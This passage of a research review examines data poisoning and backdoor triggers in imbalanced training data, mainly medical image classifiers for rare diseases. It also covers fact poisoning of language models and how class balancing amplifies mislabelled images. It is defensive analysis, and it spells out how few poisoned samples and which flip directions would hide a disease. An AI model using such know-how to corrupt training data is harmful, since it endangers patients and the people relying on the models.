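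With the same share of labels flipped, small groups of comments and photographs were harder to poison than large ones. When two-thirds of the labels were flipped, average accuracy fell by 48 points for a group of 314 comments and by 79 points for a group of 5,541. In the smallest groups, accuracy fell by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs, even at the higher flip rates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible because the model does not extend the wrong labels to the whole group.

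This is the clearest evidence against the idea that small groups need a smaller corrupted share, and the smallest groups of photographs were comparable in size to the rare classes in HAM10000. The four smallest groups had 226 to 568 training images, while the four smallest HAM10000 classes have 115 to 514. But the study included only nine groups of photographs, so the trend within images is based on few data points.

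The two studies' results may differ partly because they defined groups differently. Clusters consist of images that the network already represents in similar ways, so a wrong label on one image can easily affect predictions for the others. The network may represent images in an annotated group, such as people who share an age range and hair colour, quite differently from one another. Jagielski and colleagues compared both methods on faces, with two wrongly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The largest increase in error was 56 points for a cluster and 40 for an annotated group. On CIFAR-10, the average increase across the five worst-hit groups was 19 points for clusters based on raw pixels and 33 for clusters based on the network's last layer of features.

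Gupta and colleagues' results vary with the data in a similar way. For groups that made up about 3% of the training set, the largest models lost up to 80 points on census records, about 35 on comments and about 25 on photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the census models receive the group's defining features directly as inputs, while an image network has to infer them from pixels, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, a small class of X-rays with one distinctive sign would be easier to poison than an equally small class whose images have little in common.

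### What predicts susceptibility if size does not

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied which properties make a group vulnerable. They used linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single flat boundary. The attacker could choose both the features and the labels of the added examples, which made the attack stronger than simple label flipping. For each group, they recorded the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the classifier misclassify at least half of the group, then divided it by the size of the whole clean training set.

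One study generated 1,430 synthetic datasets and attacked 12,317 groups within them, then attacked 2,736 groups in the census data that the other studies used. Group size did not correlate strongly with how hard a group was to attack in either case.

This result is easy to misread because it measures difficulty relative to the whole dataset, not the group. It therefore bears on the arithmetic argument, which was about the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. If a group of 50 and a group of 500 both require 300 poisoned examples, the attacker needs six per member of the smaller group and 0.6 per member of the larger one. In these linear models, then, attacking a small group took no fewer poisoned examples in total, and it took more relative to the group's size.

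The geometry of a linear model makes this plausible. Its boundary can't bend around one small group, so an attacker has to shift the whole boundary, and correctly labelled examples elsewhere make that harder. A deep network can bend its boundary, so it is closer to the local learner in the theorem. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to more complex models, but suggest they could still apply to the features inside a neural network if those features preserve the important spatial relationships in the data.

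The best predictor was what they call the loss difference. To calculate it, they looked for a model that gets at least half of the target group wrong but otherwise fits the clean training data as well as possible. They then compared its loss on the clean data with the original model's. A small difference means that a model can misclassify the group without making many other errors, so the rest of the data does little to prevent the attack. The loss difference correlated strongly with the difficulty of the attack on both the synthetic and the census data, while the original model's accuracy and loss on the group did not.

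Groups were also harder to poison on average when the classes were well separated, but the difficulty varied more from group to group. In one poorly separated dataset of 2,000 examples, the hardest of the attacks that Rose and colleagues illustrate needed only 70 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the dataset. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated attacks needed between just over 5% and just under 36%.

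Rose and colleagues also looked for a more intuitive property in the census data. For some groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, they measured how many people with the same characteristics already had the label the attacker wanted. The more such people there were, the fewer poisoned examples the attack needed. Yet groups with similar values on this measure still varied widely in how much poison they required. Two groups of women in clerical jobs, similar in size, differed only in relationship status, but one required poison equal to 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 examples) and the other 2% (roughly 310).

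These findings suggest that a group is most vulnerable to poisoning when it lies close to examples with the attacker's label and far from correctly labelled examples of its own class. A rare disease that resembles a common one could therefore be vulnerable however many images it has, while a rare disease with an unmistakable appearance might not be.

### Why a rare disease may differ from a small subgroup

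In the experiments with comments and photographs, each small group shared its correct label with many examples outside the group. The 314 comments, for instance, were non-toxic and mentioned Buddhists. After an attack on them, the training set still contained tens of thousands of other non-toxic comments that were correctly labeled. A network could learn from those what a non-toxic comment looks like and apply that to the small group, which may be why the attacks on small groups had so little effect.

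A rare disease class has no larger pool of images with the same label. HAM10000 has only 115 images labeled "dermatofibroma", so if an attacker relabels half of them as moles, a model can learn the correct label only from the other half. The 6,705 mole images also reinforce the attacker's label, at least where the two conditions look alike. The resistance that Gupta and colleagues found in small groups is therefore more relevant to an uncommon presentation of a common disease than to a rare disease with its own label. This is an inference from how the experiments were set up, and none of them tested it.

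The choice of measure can also make a rare class look safer than it is. Jagielski et al. and Gupta et al. both measured damage as a loss of accuracy compared with a clean model. If a clean model detects only 30% of cases of a rare disease, the largest possible loss is 30 points, compared with 90 points for a common disease it detects 90% of the time. Rose et al. avoided this problem by excluding groups that the clean model got mostly wrong, which removed 1,602 of their 4,338 census groups. The same rule would exclude the many rare diseases that classifiers already detect poorly.

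More recent work on images has not clearly settled the question. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples in imbalanced datasets, cites earlier studies as showing that small classes are particularly susceptible, but its own attacks use triggers, which work differently from label flips. Jagielski, Gupta and Rose and their colleagues all compared groups that differed in content as well as size, so their results can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of content. A direct test would take a disease with thousands of labelled images, train the same network on progressively smaller samples of them, and compare sensitivity before and after flipping the same fraction of labels in each sample.

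### Rare topics in language models

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that language models were easier to poison on obscure topics than on popular ones. They paired each of ten popular topics with an obscure one from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They then trained existing models further on texts in which one fact, such as a founding date, was consistently wrong. After 200 such samples, the share of wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose by 53.6 percentage points for obscure topics and 34.9 for popular ones. Obscure topics were still more vulnerable when the false texts made up only 1% or 2% of the additional training data.

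Both kinds of topic received the same number of false samples. The models had presumably been trained on far fewer correct texts about the obscure topics, so the false samples made up a larger share of what the models had learned about them. The study is therefore evidence that rare knowledge takes fewer false samples to corrupt, but it can't show whether a smaller share is enough. Peng and colleagues measured popularity by web searches and Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to what was in the original training data.

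They propose two explanations for the difference. A model may store frequently repeated facts in several places, so that some copies survive an attack, and it may connect popular topics to many related ones that help it recover the correct answer. The second explanation is similar to what happened in the image and comment experiments, where similar, correctly labelled examples seemed to protect small groups. It is also supported by a further test, in which attacking popular topics and their popular neighbours simultaneously did 26% more damage than attacking the popular topics alone, while obscure topics showed no such effect.

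### Does a larger model make the problem worse?

Feldman's theory suggests that larger models could be more vulnerable, because they have more capacity to memorise small groups. Gupta and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane. Poisoning one cluster hardly moved the boundary of a simple logistic regression, because correctly labelled points nearby held it in place, but a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary to fit the poisoned cluster.

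Their main experiments agree with this. The table shows how much more accuracy the largest model lost than the smallest one, in relative terms.

| Data | Half of the group's labels flipped | Two-thirds flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 82% more | 89% more |
| Internet comments | 27% more | 45% more |
| Celebrity photographs | no difference | 22% more |

The image networks in the last row had 11 to 45 million parameters. The effect was weakest in these networks, which are the closest of the three to medical image classifiers.

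Jagielski and colleagues also found larger models more vulnerable. With one wrong image for every correct one, error on the five worst-hit face clusters rose by an average of 13 points when only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained and 39 points when the whole network was. On CIFAR-10, the increase was 33 points for a small network and 62 for a much larger one. But these comparisons don't isolate size, because the two face models used the same network and differed in how much of it was trained, and the larger CIFAR-10 network had been pretrained on other images while the smaller one had not.

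In Peng and colleagues' study of language models, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters suffered 37% more damage on popular topics than those with 70 or 72 billion, and 64% more on obscure ones. Compressed models were also more vulnerable than the originals. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier results on model size as limited and somewhat conflicting. One study it cites found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning of specific tasks but more robust to a universal backdoor. Another found no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

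The two sets of results may not contradict each other, because the attacks have different aims. Peng and colleagues tried to overwrite a fact that a model had already learned, and a larger model may have more copies of it. In the classification experiments, the model learned the task from data that included the wrong labels, and a larger model was better able to learn a separate rule for the poisoned group. Training a medical classifier on a corrupted dataset is closer to the classification experiments, so the image results are probably the better guide, although they show a modest effect.

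The effect of model size also depends on the size of the group. For large groups, Gupta and colleagues found that when two-thirds of the labels were wrong, the damage differed between models by only 2 points in the comments and 1 in the photographs. The attack did little damage to the smallest groups in any model. Models differed most on medium-sized groups. On the group of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. Results also varied more between models for medium-sized groups of photographs than for small or large ones, but there were too few of these groups to establish a pattern.

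## Does imbalance make hidden triggers easier to plant?

How well a backdoor works depends on how strongly the network associates the trigger, an artificial pattern, with one label. The three sets of experiments below used handwritten digits, small photographs and recordings of traffic, not medical images.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a label

Suppose an attacker adds the same small mark to 20 dermatofibroma images and relabels them as moles. When the network first processes one of these images, it probably gives "mole" a low score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that score. Part of the adjustment makes the network treat a dermatofibroma's appearance as evidence for a mole, but every correctly labelled dermatofibroma pushes those weights back. Nothing reverses the adjustment for the mark, because every image with the mark is labelled "mole". Over repeated passes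 through the data, the mark becomes strong evidence for a mole.

To change the diagnosis of a marked image, the trigger has to outweigh the features of the disease. Imbalance could make this easier when the disease is rare and the trigger pushes towards a common class. Suppose an image's features favour dermatofibroma over mole by 1,000 to 1, which is 6.9 in log-odds. If both classes had equally many training images, the trigger would have to contribute more than 6.9 towards mole. HAM10000 has 58 moles for every dermatofibroma, so the class prior already contributes 4.1 and the trigger has to contribute only a little over 2.8. For an equally clear mole to be classified as a dermatofibroma, the trigger would have to contribute more than 11.0.

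Imbalance should therefore help a trigger that hides a rare disease and hinder one that fakes it.

### Attack success at different imbalance ratios

*RPP* tested the rare-to-common direction on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes of roughly equal size. In the main version, the experimenters kept all the zeros and cut each of the other nine classes to as little as a 200th of that size. They then added a trigger to some images from the nine small classes and relabelled them as zeros. The attacker in this scenario can corrupt the training data but cannot control the training itself.

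With 18 poisoned images in every dataset, the attack success rate rose consistently with the imbalance ratio. It also rose when class sizes declined gradually and 45 images were poisoned. However, shrinking nine classes to create the imbalance also shrinks the whole dataset, from 60,000 images to roughly 6,300 at a ratio of 200. The same 18 images make up 0.03% of the balanced dataset and 0.3% of the most imbalanced one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from that of the poisoning rate.

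The experimenters also held the rate at 0.3%. The table shows the results for five trigger strengths, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The numbers of poisoned images are estimates based on the class sizes.

| Imbalance ratio | Poisoned images | Strength 0.8 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 6 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 180 | 14.3% | 33.7% | 39.2% | 52.3% | 90.5% |
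| 2 | about 100 | 14.8% | 37.8% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 90.3% |
| 10 | about 34 | 15.4% | 30.5% | 49.4% | 84.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | about 20 | 23.0% | 39.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 200 | about 19 | 36.0% | 49.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Imbalance made the most difference to triggers of medium strength. At strength 4, success rose from 39% on balanced data to nearly 100% at a ratio of 100, although the attacker had only a ninth as many poisoned images. The strongest trigger also worked on balanced data, and the weaker ones improved little until the ratio passed 10. Success at strength 4 doubled between ratios of 10 and 100, a range that includes HAM10000's ratio of 58.

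A separate test used nine kinds of trigger, all weaker than 0.8, at the same 0.3% rate. Success rose for all nine, from a range of 14% to 36% on balanced data to 22% to 55% at a ratio of 200. *RPP* considers defences unnecessary when success is below 50%. That is a lenient standard for medicine, where a trigger that hid a third of cancers would be a serious problem.

Even with the overall poisoning rate held fixed, a larger share of the small classes was poisoned when the dataset was imbalanced. In the balanced dataset, the 180 poisoned images were 0.3% of the about 54,000 images of the digits one to nine. At a ratio of 200, the 19 poisoned images were 7% of about 270. The experiment can't show whether the attack worked better because the model was biased towards the largest class, because it had few clean examples of the small classes, or because more of each small class was poisoned.

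### Images the model would have misread anyway

The attack success rate counts every triggered image that the model assigns to the attacker's class, including those it would have put there without a trigger. A model trained on 30 examples per class makes many such mistakes, and *RPP* does not report how often the model misclassified untriggered images of the small classes as the largest class.

On MNIST, at an imbalance ratio of 100, the weakest trigger succeeded on 23% of images, so ordinary errors probably account for no more than about that share. The trigger of strength 4 succeeded on 100%, which leaves at least 77 points for the trigger itself, compared with at most 39 on balanced data. Imbalance therefore appears to make hidden triggers easier to plant on MNIST.

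CIFAR-10 provides much weaker evidence. Success was close to 100% at every imbalance ratio, too high to show a trend. When random noise was added to the triggered photographs, success at one noise level fell to 77% for the model trained on balanced data but only to 97.5% for the model trained at a ratio of 200. The trigger may have been more robust in the second model, but a model that favours one class could also assign most noisy images to that class.

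Intermediate results from the same dataset show that the attack success rate can be misleading. After 20 passes through the training data at a ratio of 200, it was already 85%, but the model's AUROC for the small classes was only 0.585, close to guessing. The model probably put most images of small classes into the largest one whether or not they had a trigger.

### When imbalance gets in the way

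In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, listing imbalance among the factors that hinder a backdoor. They gave several reasons. An attacker who picks images at random gets few from rare classes, so the model trains on few examples in which the trigger overrides a rare disease's features. If the target class is common, the model has to learn two very different kinds of image under one label. If the target class is rare, poisoned images can outnumber the real ones. Strong augmentation, which many developers use to help rare classes, can also distort the trigger.

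The two studies set up their attacks differently.

| | *RPP* | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Training data only | The whole training process |
| Source of poisoned images | Small classes | All classes, or only the target class in clean-label attacks |
| Target class | Usually the largest | Common, medium and rare in turn |
| Amount of poison | Usually 0.3% of the dataset | 10% of the dataset in two established attacks, or 50–80% of the target class in clean-label attacks |
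| Imbalance ratio | 1 to 200 | 50 (CIFAR-10) and 10 (CIFAR-100) |
| Comparison with balanced data | Yes | No |

The last row matters most. Pang and colleagues did not run their attacks on balanced data, so their results can't show that imbalance lowered success. Only one kind of attack clearly performed poorly on the imbalanced data.

On CIFAR-10, the three attacks that changed labels succeeded on 92% to 97% of triggered images on average, whether the target class was common, medium or rare. The two clean-label attacks succeeded on 85% to 95% when the target class was common or medium, but on only 34% and 41% when it was rare. Pang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of images, because a clean-label attack can poison only images already in the target class. If the largest class had 5,000 images, the smallest had 100, so an attacker who poisoned half of the smallest class would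 have only 50 poisoned images.

Their prediction that rare images would be harder to flip did not hold up. When the target was a common class, three of the four established attacks worked better on images from rare classes than on those from common ones, and on CIFAR-100 all four did. Ordinary errors may explain part of this, since the models misclassified about a third of rare-class CIFAR-10 photographs even without a trigger. Still, these results are in the same direction as those on MNIST.

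The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *RPP* found that imbalance helps an attacker make a model label rare cases as common ones, which in medical imaging would hide a disease. The attacks that failed in Pang and colleagues' study were clean-label attacks whose trigger was meant to produce a rare label, which would cause a false alarm.

The label-changing attacks seem to contradict the earlier calculation, because they produced rare labels about as easily as common ones. The amount of poison probably explains this. If class sizes on CIFAR-10 declined at a steady rate, 10% of the dataset would be about 1,400 images. Adding that many to a class with 100 real images would make its label one of the more frequent in the dataset, so the prior would no longer make the attack harder. But a rare target doesn't prevent a backdoor at low poisoning rates either. *RPP* also used a small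 class as the target on CIFAR-10 and achieved over 90% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

Pang and colleagues' results also allow a more direct test of the bias towards common classes, because they repeated their experiments with logit adjustment. This training method counteracts the bias by using label frequencies to offset each class's scores. If the bias helps an attacker hide rare classes, logit adjustment should weaken rare-to-common attacks and strengthen common-to-rare attacks. Across five attacks and two datasets, each of these changes occurred in nine of ten comparisons. In the clearest case, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 64% when turning rare images into common ones, and rose from 94% to nearly 100% in the opposite direction.

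Part of that fall must come from a drop in ordinary errors, because logit adjustment also raised the model's accuracy on untriggered rare images from 65% to 84%. Even so, the pattern is good evidence that the bias itself affects backdoors. *RPP* found a smaller effect in the same direction on CIFAR-10, where logit adjustment lowered success from 99.7% to 94.3% at a ratio of 200 and hardly changed it at a ratio of 2.

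### Forty-eight mislabelled trucks

Harrison Dahme, a partner at the investment firm Hack VC, makes a much stronger claim about rare classes in his preprint *Poisoned Acoustics* (2025). He trained a small network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings, of which 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. After he relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

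Those figures are hard to reconcile. If the clean model had recognised the trucks, losing 95.7% of a class that makes up 2.7% of the data should have reduced accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme estimates a similar loss of 2.9 points and argues that it would disappear in the variation between training runs, but his table shows no loss.

The most likely explanation is that the clean model already missed most trucks. Labelling every vehicle a car would give an accuracy of 84.4%. The clean model was only 3.2 points more accurate than that, so it can't have recognised many of the other vehicles unless it also misclassified a fair number of cars.

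The results with larger doses of poison fit this explanation. Success was 95.7% with 48 flips, 94.9% with 96 and 95.7% with 192. The training set contained only about 182 trucks, so 48 flips left the model about 134 to learn from, while 192 would have left none.

The damage is also far greater than expected from the flip fraction. Relabelling 48 of 182 trucks gives an *f* of 26%. By the formula for random omission flips, an unmistakable truck would still have a posterior of 0.74. If errors rose in proportion to the wrong labels, as in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, the network would miss about a quarter of the trucks.

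Dahme's table gives the clean model's truck-to-car rate as about zero, which contradicts this explanation unless the clean model misclassified trucks as some other vehicle, such as buses. Gains on other classes could also have hidden the loss. Results for each class before the attack would settle the question, but the preprint gives only overall accuracy and the truck-to-car rate.

The same problem affects the preprint's claims about triggers. In a second experiment, Dahme added a small patch to the image-like network inputs made from the 48 relabelled recordings. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with and without the patch. Dahme concludes that the trigger becomes redundant in a small class, because too few clean examples remain for the model to learn what a truck sounds like.

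However, 37 out of 39 is 94.87%, and the test set could plausibly have contained 39 trucks. If the model already classified 37 of them as cars, the patch could change at most two results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the network learned the trigger. Testing the patch on vehicles that the model normally recognised would have been more informative.

The underlying idea may still be right for very small classes. Each poisoned image removes one correct example from its class, so a large enough backdoor attack would also reduce ordinary sensitivity. A direct test would need a model that recognises the rare class accurately before the attack.

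### Does the number or the share of poisoned images matter?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a healthcare model, and that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. If so, a hospital network with a million images would be no safer than one with 10,000.

Abtahi and colleagues' review summarises earlier experiments and reports no new ones. For the image classifiers most common in radiology and pathology, it lists attacks that used 100 to 500 poisoned images in datasets of 10,000 to a million and succeeded 70% to 95% of the time. Most of these experiments used everyday photographs, though some used medical images. For language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, it lists attacks that used 250 to 500 poisoned samples and succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. They cite a study to support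 the claim that dataset size does not matter, but elsewhere they list that study as evidence on language models.

Ranges like these are compatible with a constant number of poisoned images but don't establish one. The smallest datasets might have needed 100 poisoned images and the largest 500. That would still be an important result, since the dataset would have grown a hundredfold and the poison only fivefold, but it would mean that more clean data offers some protection. Showing that the number is constant requires experiments that enlarge the clean dataset and keep everything else the same.

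Abtahi and colleagues attribute this to repetition. If a network passes over its training data three to five times, it processes 250 poisoned images a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images there are. This explanation is plausible for an artificial trigger because clean images don't contain it, so adding more of them provides no evidence against the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

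Whether the number or the proportion of poisoned images matters more depends on how many correctly labelled images contain the feature the attacker exploits. The number matters most if almost none do, and the proportion matters most if many do. Label flipping is much less likely to depend mainly on the number, because every correctly labelled image of the disease is evidence against the wrong labels.

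This distinction affects the review's main example, in which 250 poisoned images in a dataset of a million cause a model to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. A demographic group is not an artificial trigger, because many clean images also come from patients in that group. If the dataset also held 1,000 correctly labelled cancers from the targeted group, the 250 wrong labels would make up 20% of that group's cancer images. With 10,000 correctly labelled cancers, they would make up 2.4% and probably have little effect. More data would help here, provided it included more correctly labelled cancers from that group.

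Even for artificial triggers, the number of poisoned images needed varies across the image experiments. On MNIST, about 180 poisoned images with a trigger of strength 4 achieved 39% success in the balanced dataset, while about 20 achieved 100% at an imbalance ratio of 100. The type of trigger also matters. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, two clean-label attacks each poisoned 80% of a rare target class, but one succeeded on 90% of triggered images and the other on 5%.

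The reasoning about why clean data may not dilute a trigger therefore carries over from language models to images, but the figure of a few hundred poisoned examples does not. That figure may not even be possible for a rare disease. HAM10000 contains 115 dermatofibromas, so an attacker cannot relabel several hundred. Relabelling half would leave the network with only 57 or 58 correct examples, and its sensitivity to the disease on images without the trigger would probably fall enough to make the attack easier to notice.

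An attacker can plant a backdoor that affects a small class by poisoning images from other classes. In Pang and colleagues' label-changing attacks on CIFAR-10, most poisoned images came from common classes, yet the trigger caused the models to assign 92% to 96% of rare-class images to a common class.

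## Do class balancing and augmentation amplify the damage?

Developers usually respond to imbalance by giving rare classes more influence in training. Class balancing repeats or up-weights existing rare-class images, and augmentation adds altered, mixed or synthetic ones. Both methods use labels to identify rare-class images. An image wrongly labeled as the rare disease (a false-alarm flip) therefore gains as much influence as a real case, while a real case labeled as something else (an omission flip) gains none.

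### Three ways to balance classes

Oversampling repeats rare-class images until every class appears about equally often. Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the dataset as it is but multiplies each image's loss by a class weight:

class weight = *N* / (*K* × *n*)

Here *N* is the number of training images, *K* the number of classes and *n* the number of images with that class's label. Oversampling and loss weighting have the same effect on average, because repeating an image ten times and multiplying its loss by ten both make its influence on the network ten times as strong. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) uses both methods as baselines in an experiment on handwritten fours and nines, with up to 200 images of a nine for every image of a four.

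Logit adjustment corrects the class scores instead. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*:

adjusted score = score − *τ* × log(*π*)

*π* is the share of training labels that belong to the class, and *τ* sets the strength of the correction, where 0 means no correction and 1 means a full one. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the formula from Bayes' rule. A posterior is proportional to the class prior multiplied by how well the image fits the class, so taking logarithms turns the prior into a separate term that a developer can subtract.

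The developer can apply this correction after training or build it into the loss. In the second version, the training algorithm adds *τ* × log(*π*) to each score, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both versions for a dataset in which the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five. At that ratio, inverse-frequency weighting would make one image of the rarest species count as much as about 1,300 images of the most common.

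### Why the direction of the flip matters

In the running example of 10,000 images, 30 false-alarm flips leave 130 images with the rare label and 9,870 with the common one. Each rare-labelled image therefore has about 76 times the class weight of a common-labelled one.

Building logit adjustment into the loss has a similar effect. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) shows that an image with a rare label then changes the network more than an image with a common label and the same score. If the network starts by giving both classes equal scores, the initial ratio in the running example is again 76.

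Suppose an ideal model would learn a posterior of *q* for some image without balancing, and *w* is the ratio of the class weights. With balancing, it learns:

balanced posterior = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

The table shows calculated results for the running example. After 30 omission flips, only 70 rare labels remain, which raises *w* to 142.

| Wrong labels | Images affected | Posterior without balancing | Posterior with balancing |
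|---|---|---|---|
| 30 false-alarm flips at random | All clearly healthy images | 0.3% | 19% |
| 30 false-alarm flips within one appearance | The 300 clearly healthy images that share it | 10% | 89% |
| 30 omission flips at random | Unmistakable cases | 70% | 99.7% |
| 30 omission flips among 35 early-stage images | Unmistakable early-stage cases | 14% | 96% |

Class balancing protects the ideal model against omission flips. Five correct labels outweigh 30 wrong ones, so the model still recognises the early stage. An attacker would have to relabel all 35 images to hide that stage.

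Balancing worsens the damage from false-alarm flips. At a threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced model classifies all 300 healthy images in the second row correctly, because only a tenth of them have the wrong label. The balanced model flags all 300. Four wrong labels in that group would be enough to cause this, compared with 151 without balancing.

Random false-alarm flips look harmless in the table because 19% is still below the threshold. Using a threshold of 0.5 after balancing is equivalent to using the rare label's frequency as the threshold before balancing. Random flips in either direction don't change an ideal model's decisions at that threshold.

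But this holds only if the flips are spread evenly within each appearance. Suppose the 9,900 healthy images show 198 appearances, with 50 images of each. Thirty random flips would hit about 28 of these groups, usually once each. With balancing, one rare label would outweigh the 49 correct ones in its group, so the balanced model would flag about 14% of healthy patients, while the unbalanced model would flag none.

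Balancing also changes which healthy images are vulnerable. An earlier example had 80 images with the same ambiguous appearance, 20 of which showed the disease. A balanced model flags every image with a clean posterior above 1%, so it flags all 80 before any attack, and an attacker gains little by relabelling them. The extra damage affects images that look clearly healthy, which make up most of a screening programme's images.

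Some false-alarm flips may help. In *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, Hu, Liu and colleagues add label noise to imbalanced data and report that suitable noise can correct a biased decision boundary. The noise presumably acts as a form of class balancing, so an already balanced model would gain less from it.

### Do class weights still matter after long training?

When labels conflict, the ideal model's prediction depends on the total weight of each label. A real network can often fit every training label, including the conflicting ones, which leaves very little error for the class weights to multiply.

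In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks on photographs of 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with class weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images each network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had practically disappeared. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights classified a test image the same way, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

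Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain mathematically why the effect of importance weighting fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on images of cats and dogs after 500 passes through the training data.

A network trained for that long on poisoned data would probably have fitted the wrong labels too. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, the error rate of such networks roughly matched the share of wrong labels. If that held in the running example, 30 false-alarm flips within one appearance would make the network flag only about 10% of similar healthy images. But the network would also lose most of its protection against omission flips and could miss about 30% of cases.

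Many developers don't train networks this way. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights restored some of the class weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, a standard component of many image networks. Early stopping should also preserve the effect, since class weights matter most early in training. It keeps a network from memorising individual wrong labels, but it also means class weights can still amplify false-alarm flips.

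Logit adjustment after training can't fade, because the developer applies it to the finished model. But it assumes that label frequencies match the prior the model has learned. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the prior from the model's own average predictions. On two large photograph datasets, this raised the accuracy of existing methods for imbalanced data by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, so those methods had not removed all the bias.

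Other experiments confirm that balancing can change a real network considerably. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, at an imbalance ratio of 100. With class-balanced sampling, the network correctly classified 18.2% of images from the rarest classes and 64.3% from the most common. Adding logit adjustment raised the first figure to 31.4% and lowered the second to 48.7%.

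Such a double correction could be dangerous with poisoned data. In the running example, it would raise the ratio from 76 to about 5,800. Even random false-alarm flips would then give every healthy image a posterior probability of disease of about 95%, so an ideal model would classify everyone as diseased.

Wrong labels also make it harder to choose class weights, as *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) points out for malware classification. It combines several models trained with different weights to address this. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* proposes weighting each image by whether it reduces the error on a separate validation set. This should reduce the influence of wrong labels if the validation set is correctly labeled and includes enough rare cases.

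None of these experiments varied both the direction of label flips and the class weights. The closest evidence comes from Pang and colleagues' work on triggers, in which logit adjustment usually weakened rare-to-common attacks and strengthened common-to-rare ones, as the calculations predict.

### Methods that up-weight difficult images

Class balancing can't help a small group that has no label of its own, such as an unusual presentation of a common disease. Some methods try to find these groups by up-weighting the images that a network has difficulty learning.

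*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods on poisoned photographs of birds and faces. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the images the first misclassified. GEORGE clusters images by their features and gives smaller clusters more influence.

For the trigger and subpopulation attacks, the experimenters relabeled images from common groups as the class that contained the rarest group, which is the same direction as a false-alarm flip. The poisoned images made up 1% of the training set in the trigger attacks and 2% in the subpopulation attack. To isolate the effect of amplification, they ran each method normally and then again with the poisoned images excluded from the up-weighted set.

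| Data and method | Attack | Success without up-weighted poison | Success with up-weighted poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Just Train Twice | Trigger | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Birds, Just Train Twice | Trigger | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| Birds, GEORGE | Trigger | 0.4% | 15.8% |
| Birds, Just Train Twice | Subpopulation | 0.8% | 31.4% |
| Birds, Just Train Twice | Clean-label, on chosen images | 13.3% | 20.0% |

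This is strong evidence that up-weighting can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Ordinary errors can't explain the trigger results, because the experimenters counted only test images that the model classified correctly without the trigger. The last row is much weaker evidence, because each of the three runs had five target images and the difference is a single image out of 15.

The methods failed to distinguish poisoned images from rare ones. They up-weighted at least 98% of the poisoned images and 93% to 97% of the rarest group, but at most 12.5% of images from the common groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled images are likely to have a higher loss than correctly labelled images from a small group. A method that selects images with high loss would then favour the poisoned images over the rare ones.

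Unlike class weights, these methods might also amplify omission flips. A network that has learned to recognise a disease will have difficulty with a diseased image labelled as healthy, so Just Train Twice would repeat that image. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that methods for imbalanced data tend to favour images with a high loss, while methods for wrong labels tend to favour images with a low one.

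A related problem affects methods that aim for equal error rates across groups of people. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that tightening this requirement made models more vulnerable to poisoning. The attack placed examples in the smallest group, under its least frequent label, and the model lost accuracy on the majority as it equalised performance across groups. Accuracy fell further than in unconstrained models even when the attacker could only choose which correctly labelled examples to add. The study concerns fairness constraints, not class weights, but both increase the influence of individual examples in small groups.

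### A clean-label attack that balancing disrupted

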